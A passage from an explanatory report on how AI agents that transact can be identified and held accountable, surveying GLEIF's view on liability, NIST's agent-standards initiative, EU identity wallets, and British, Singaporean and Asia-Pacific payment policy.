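GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already allocate liability and that businesses mainly lack practical ways to prove who authorised an agent. This seems right for disputes about authority. In the file trade, a buyer also has to find the seller's operator, prove that the file was bad, and decide whether to sue over 10. If the same seller cheated 3,600 buyers, a regulator or platform could recover the combined 36,000 for all of them, but only if it acted before the operator emptied its accounts.

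### Official standards

Public authorities have only begun working on agent identity. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on how to identify them and control what they can access. The paper deals mainly with agents that organisations run themselves, which are easier to identify than a stranger's agent in an open marketplace.

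The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, but not whose system it is. The EU's digital identity wallets could help show whose it is. Member states are due to offer them to citizens by the end of 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar wallet for businesses. A company could use a business wallet to sign the permission its purchasing agent carries, and a seller could use one to show who is responsible for its listing.

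In Britain, The Payments Association expected the Treasury to respond by the end of 2026 to a consultation that covers payments by AI agents. It did not expect policy statements from the Financial Conduct Authority until 2027 or 2028. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework that advises organisations to make particular people accountable for what their AI agents do.

Payment companies in Asia-Pacific have started to look at rules that would work across borders. Bacudo (2026), in *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group*, reports that an industry association began a 12-month programme at the Singapore FinTech Festival in November, covering Singapore, India, Vietnam, Japan, Australia and Korea. It will recommend non-binding policies for agents that make payments. A dishonest seller elsewhere could still reach buyers in those six countries.
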